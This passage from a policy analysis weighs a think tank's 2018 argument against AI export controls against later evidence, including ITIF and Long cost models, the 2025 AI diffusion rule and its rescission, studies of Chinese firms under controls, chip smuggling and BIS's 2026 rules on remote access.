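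BIS credited "certain comments" on the 2018 and 2020 notices when it dropped the distinction between emerging and foundational technologies, but it did not name the commenters. If the Center's letter was among those comments, it contributed to a change that weakened the Center's own case.

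## Have later AI export controls borne out the Center's argument?

Later controls have borne out the Center's argument only in part. American companies have lost sales because of them, as the Center predicted. But Chinese buyers have found American chips harder to replace than the Center's argument implies, and the figures for lost research come from models that assume the loss. The argument about AI software is still largely untested, because BIS withdrew its one broad control on AI models before companies had to comply.

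### How much would controls cost?

The Center gave no figure for lost sales, but ITIF's *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* estimated in May 2019 that new controls could cost American firms $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years and threaten 18,000 to 74,000 jobs. The estimate covered some of the technologies BIS had listed, not just AI.

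ITIF got this range by assuming that the affected exports would fall by 5, 10 or 20 per cent. Both ends of the range imply a base of about $282 billion ($14.1 billion is 5 per cent of $282 billion, and $56.3 billion is 20 per cent of $281.5 billion), so a 10 per cent cut would cost about $28 billion. The job losses are also proportional, at about 1,300 for every billion dollars. The model therefore gives an idea of how much trade was exposed, but the size of the loss depends on the assumed cut. In May 2019 BIS had not yet proposed a control on AI that could have been used to estimate that cut.

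ITIF wanted controls only on emerging products that give a "specific, identifiable, and qualitative military advantage", and preferred controls agreed with other governments. It did not conclude that BIS should exempt AI. It also advised against controls on established technologies, which is close to the Center's second argument.

A later ITIF model deals with semiconductors. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimated what would happen if American chip companies lost some or all of their sales to China:

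| Share of China sales lost | First-year loss of sales | Fall in US chip research spending |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (full decoupling) | $77 billion | $14 billion |
| 50% | $38 billion | $7 billion |
| 25% | $19 billion | $3 billion |
| 10% (ban on sales to listed companies) | $8 billion | $1 billion |

The $77 billion is Long's estimate of American chip firms' total sales to China in 2024. Long presents full decoupling as hypothetical and notes that actual controls have been much more limited.

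To estimate the lost research spending, Long multiplied lost sales by 17.7 per cent, the share of revenue that the industry spent on research in 2024. Long considers this cautious, because companies usually cut that share when their revenue falls. But a company can also protect its research spending and accept lower profits. Long therefore assumed the link between sales and research that was central to the Center's argument.

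Long also assumed that other suppliers would pick up all the lost sales, with South Korean firms gaining about $21 billion and Chinese firms $9 billion. That breakdown is doubtful because Long assigned American firms about half of Chinese purchases of every type of chip, including memory, where they have only 25 per cent of the world market. This probably exaggerates what South Korean memory makers would gain.

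### From AI software to chips and model weights

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the technology for making them. Chip controls limit how much AI Chinese companies can train or run, and they avoid the problems of definition and copying that CSET had seen in software controls. In *AI Export Controls*, a student note in a Berkeley law journal, Cremean (2025) argues that agencies have avoided substantial controls on AI software because many such controls would not work.

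CSET had advised against chip controls in 2019, and the Center had not discussed them.

BIS returned to AI models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, with the AI diffusion rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the rule divided countries into three groups for chip exports. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained under tight restrictions. All other countries faced limits on total computing power, although a buyer could get roughly 1,700 advanced chips a year under an exception for small orders.

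The rule also introduced the first export control on the weights of trained AI models. It applied to closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, that total included later training as well as the initial run. BIS would normally refuse a licence to send the weights to a company from outside the United States and its listed allies.

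BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that more capable models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and could also support cyberattacks, mass surveillance and advanced military uses.

BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) sets out two large exemptions to the control. It did not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, or to closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even those past the 10^26 threshold. For example, an American company giving a Brazilian firm the weights of a closed model trained with twice that amount of computing would have needed a licence only if no open-weight model was more powerful.

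On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS under the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, in November 2026. The model-weight control therefore produced no record of refused licences or lost customers against which to check the Center's predictions.

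### Castro's objection to the diffusion rule

When BIS released the rule, Daniel Castro, who had co-signed the 2018 letter, criticised it in a statement for ITIF. Some of the reasoning was the same. He wrote that money spent on Chinese chips instead of American ones moves revenue from American research to China. He also expected that many countries forced to choose between the United States and China would pick the supplier that was not threatening to cut them off. The Center had made a similar point about individual customers in 2018.

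Castro also argued that the control would do little for security, a point the Center had not made in its letter. He said foreign competitors could avoid the rule by using open-weight models, while American companies with closed models would have to comply.

Castro did not mention that the rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. The rule would therefore have burdened an American company only when its model was better than anything a foreign rival could download. His objection still has some force, since many customers would accept a slightly worse model if it were free. But BIS could not easily have treated open and closed models alike, because the EAR do not cover published software.

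The 2025 statement also dropped the claim that AI was too old to control and extended the opposition to hardware. Castro called the earlier chip restrictions "misguided". The claim that foreign firms will replace American ones is easier to test for chips, because there is some evidence on what buyers and sellers did.

### What happened to American sellers and Chinese buyers?

American suppliers lost business when their Chinese customers came under export controls. Macchiavelli, in *Back & Forth 5*, a written debate published by CSIS, cites a 2024 study by Crosignani and colleagues, which found that the suppliers' revenue, profitability and market value fell and that they could not easily find other customers. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also summarizes the study, and reports that bank lending to the suppliers and their employment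 fell too. These findings support the first step of the Center's argument, that export controls would lose American firms business. Neither summary reports the next step, a fall in research spending.

AI chips may also be easier to sell elsewhere than most controlled goods. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that manufacturers have struggled to keep up with demand. In a shortage, a company can sell to other buyers the chips it cannot sell to China. The share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose more than 1,300 per cent between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and October 2026, though the company has since lost over $2 trillion in value. The controls seem unlikely to have left Nvidia short of money for research, though it might have earned more without them.

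Liu and colleagues studied how Chinese firms were affected by a 2007 rule that required American exporters to get a licence for certain dual-use goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China. BIS first planned to cover 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after public comments and a review. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after the rule. This comparison helps separate the rule's effect from the general growth of Chinese industry.

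Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent of their earlier average. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent. Suppliers in other countries therefore did not make up for the lost American goods, contrary to what the Center expected for AI.

But BIS had chosen the goods partly by whether China could get them from another country, so goods with ready foreign suppliers were less likely to be controlled. A control on all of AI would have covered many products that were easy to replace, and foreign firms would probably have taken more of those sales.

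The affected firms also increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies. These results support CSET's 2019 prediction that buyers cut off from American products would develop their own.

Research spending and patents do not show that China ended up ahead of where it would otherwise have been, because they mostly measure effort. A company that has to invent a part it used to buy will spend more on research, but its own version may arrive late or work less well.

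### The case for the controls

In their reply to Macchiavelli, Navin Girishankar of CSIS and Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official who had helped present the diffusion rule, accept that controls cost American firms sales. But they argue that it would be worse if China used foreign technology to reach the frontier sooner, developed substitutes and then displaced American products worldwide, which they think could happen. To prevent that, they write, Washington has to persuade its allies to block other sources of supply.

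Girishankar and Borman also argue that critics use the wrong comparison. China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before the current controls, under programmes such as "Made in China 2025", so its progress should be compared with what it would have achieved without them. They believe the controls have slowed China down. Their evidence is that Chinese AI developers pay double the market price for smuggled chips and that Chinese-made chips still lag behind the best, despite large subsidies.

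High prices are good evidence that the chips are scarce in China, but they do not show how much the scarcity has delayed Chinese AI. Girishankar and Borman do not estimate the delay, and they concede that it helps only if the United States uses the time to invest and innovate. Macchiavelli points to signs that China is catching up anyway. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with advanced chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later built competitive AI models at a fraction of the usual computing cost. Each side can explain the other's examples, because nobody can observe what China would have built with unlimited access to American chips.

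Cremean applied the three factors in Section 1758 to this evidence and concluded that hardware controls bring limited benefits and may be counterproductive overall. This is close to the Center's view of the costs, but Cremean recommends narrow controls and continued review rather than an exemption for AI.

### The position in December 2026

The United States still bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but its policy on less powerful ones has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet earlier American limits. It reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

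BIS put the H200 decision into effect in January 2026. It now considers applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and that BIS will still normally refuse permission to send them to China from a third country.

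Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre chips to China in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to a Bloomberg report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Four such quarters would be worth $9.6 billion, about an eighth of the loss Long estimated for a full decoupling. But Nvidia stopped selling while it still had American approval, so a refusal by BIS does not explain the lost sales.

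Chinese companies have also obtained restricted chips illegally or rented them abroad. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). Megaspeed also provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to the news summary *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

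The Center did not consider smuggling or remote access in 2018. Companies have used both to get around the controls. This is also evidence against the idea that customers who are refused a product can easily buy it elsewhere, since a company with a good Chinese alternative would have little reason to pay double for a smuggled Nvidia chip.

On 19 November 2026 BIS moved to close these routes. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, which is about 760 advanced chips at the rate the White House used for the diffusion rule. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,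 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

The rule has already cost companies business. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since BIS issued the rule. The Center had predicted losses of this kind, although foreign cloud companies will bear some of this loss, and the delayed business may return.

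Chip controls do not directly prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. US officials have accused Chinese companies of doing this with American models. Distillation requires access only to the stronger model's outputs, so the abandoned control on model weights would not have stopped it either. The Center's letter did not address distillation, which gives American companies a commercial reason to want some limits on foreign access to their AI.

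Some American firms now use Chinese open-weight models. This fits the Center's warning about foreign competitors, but not its prediction that those competitors would win customers cut off by export controls. Export controls don't stop American firms from buying American models, so these firms must have chosen Chinese ones for other reasons, such as price or the freedom to modify them.
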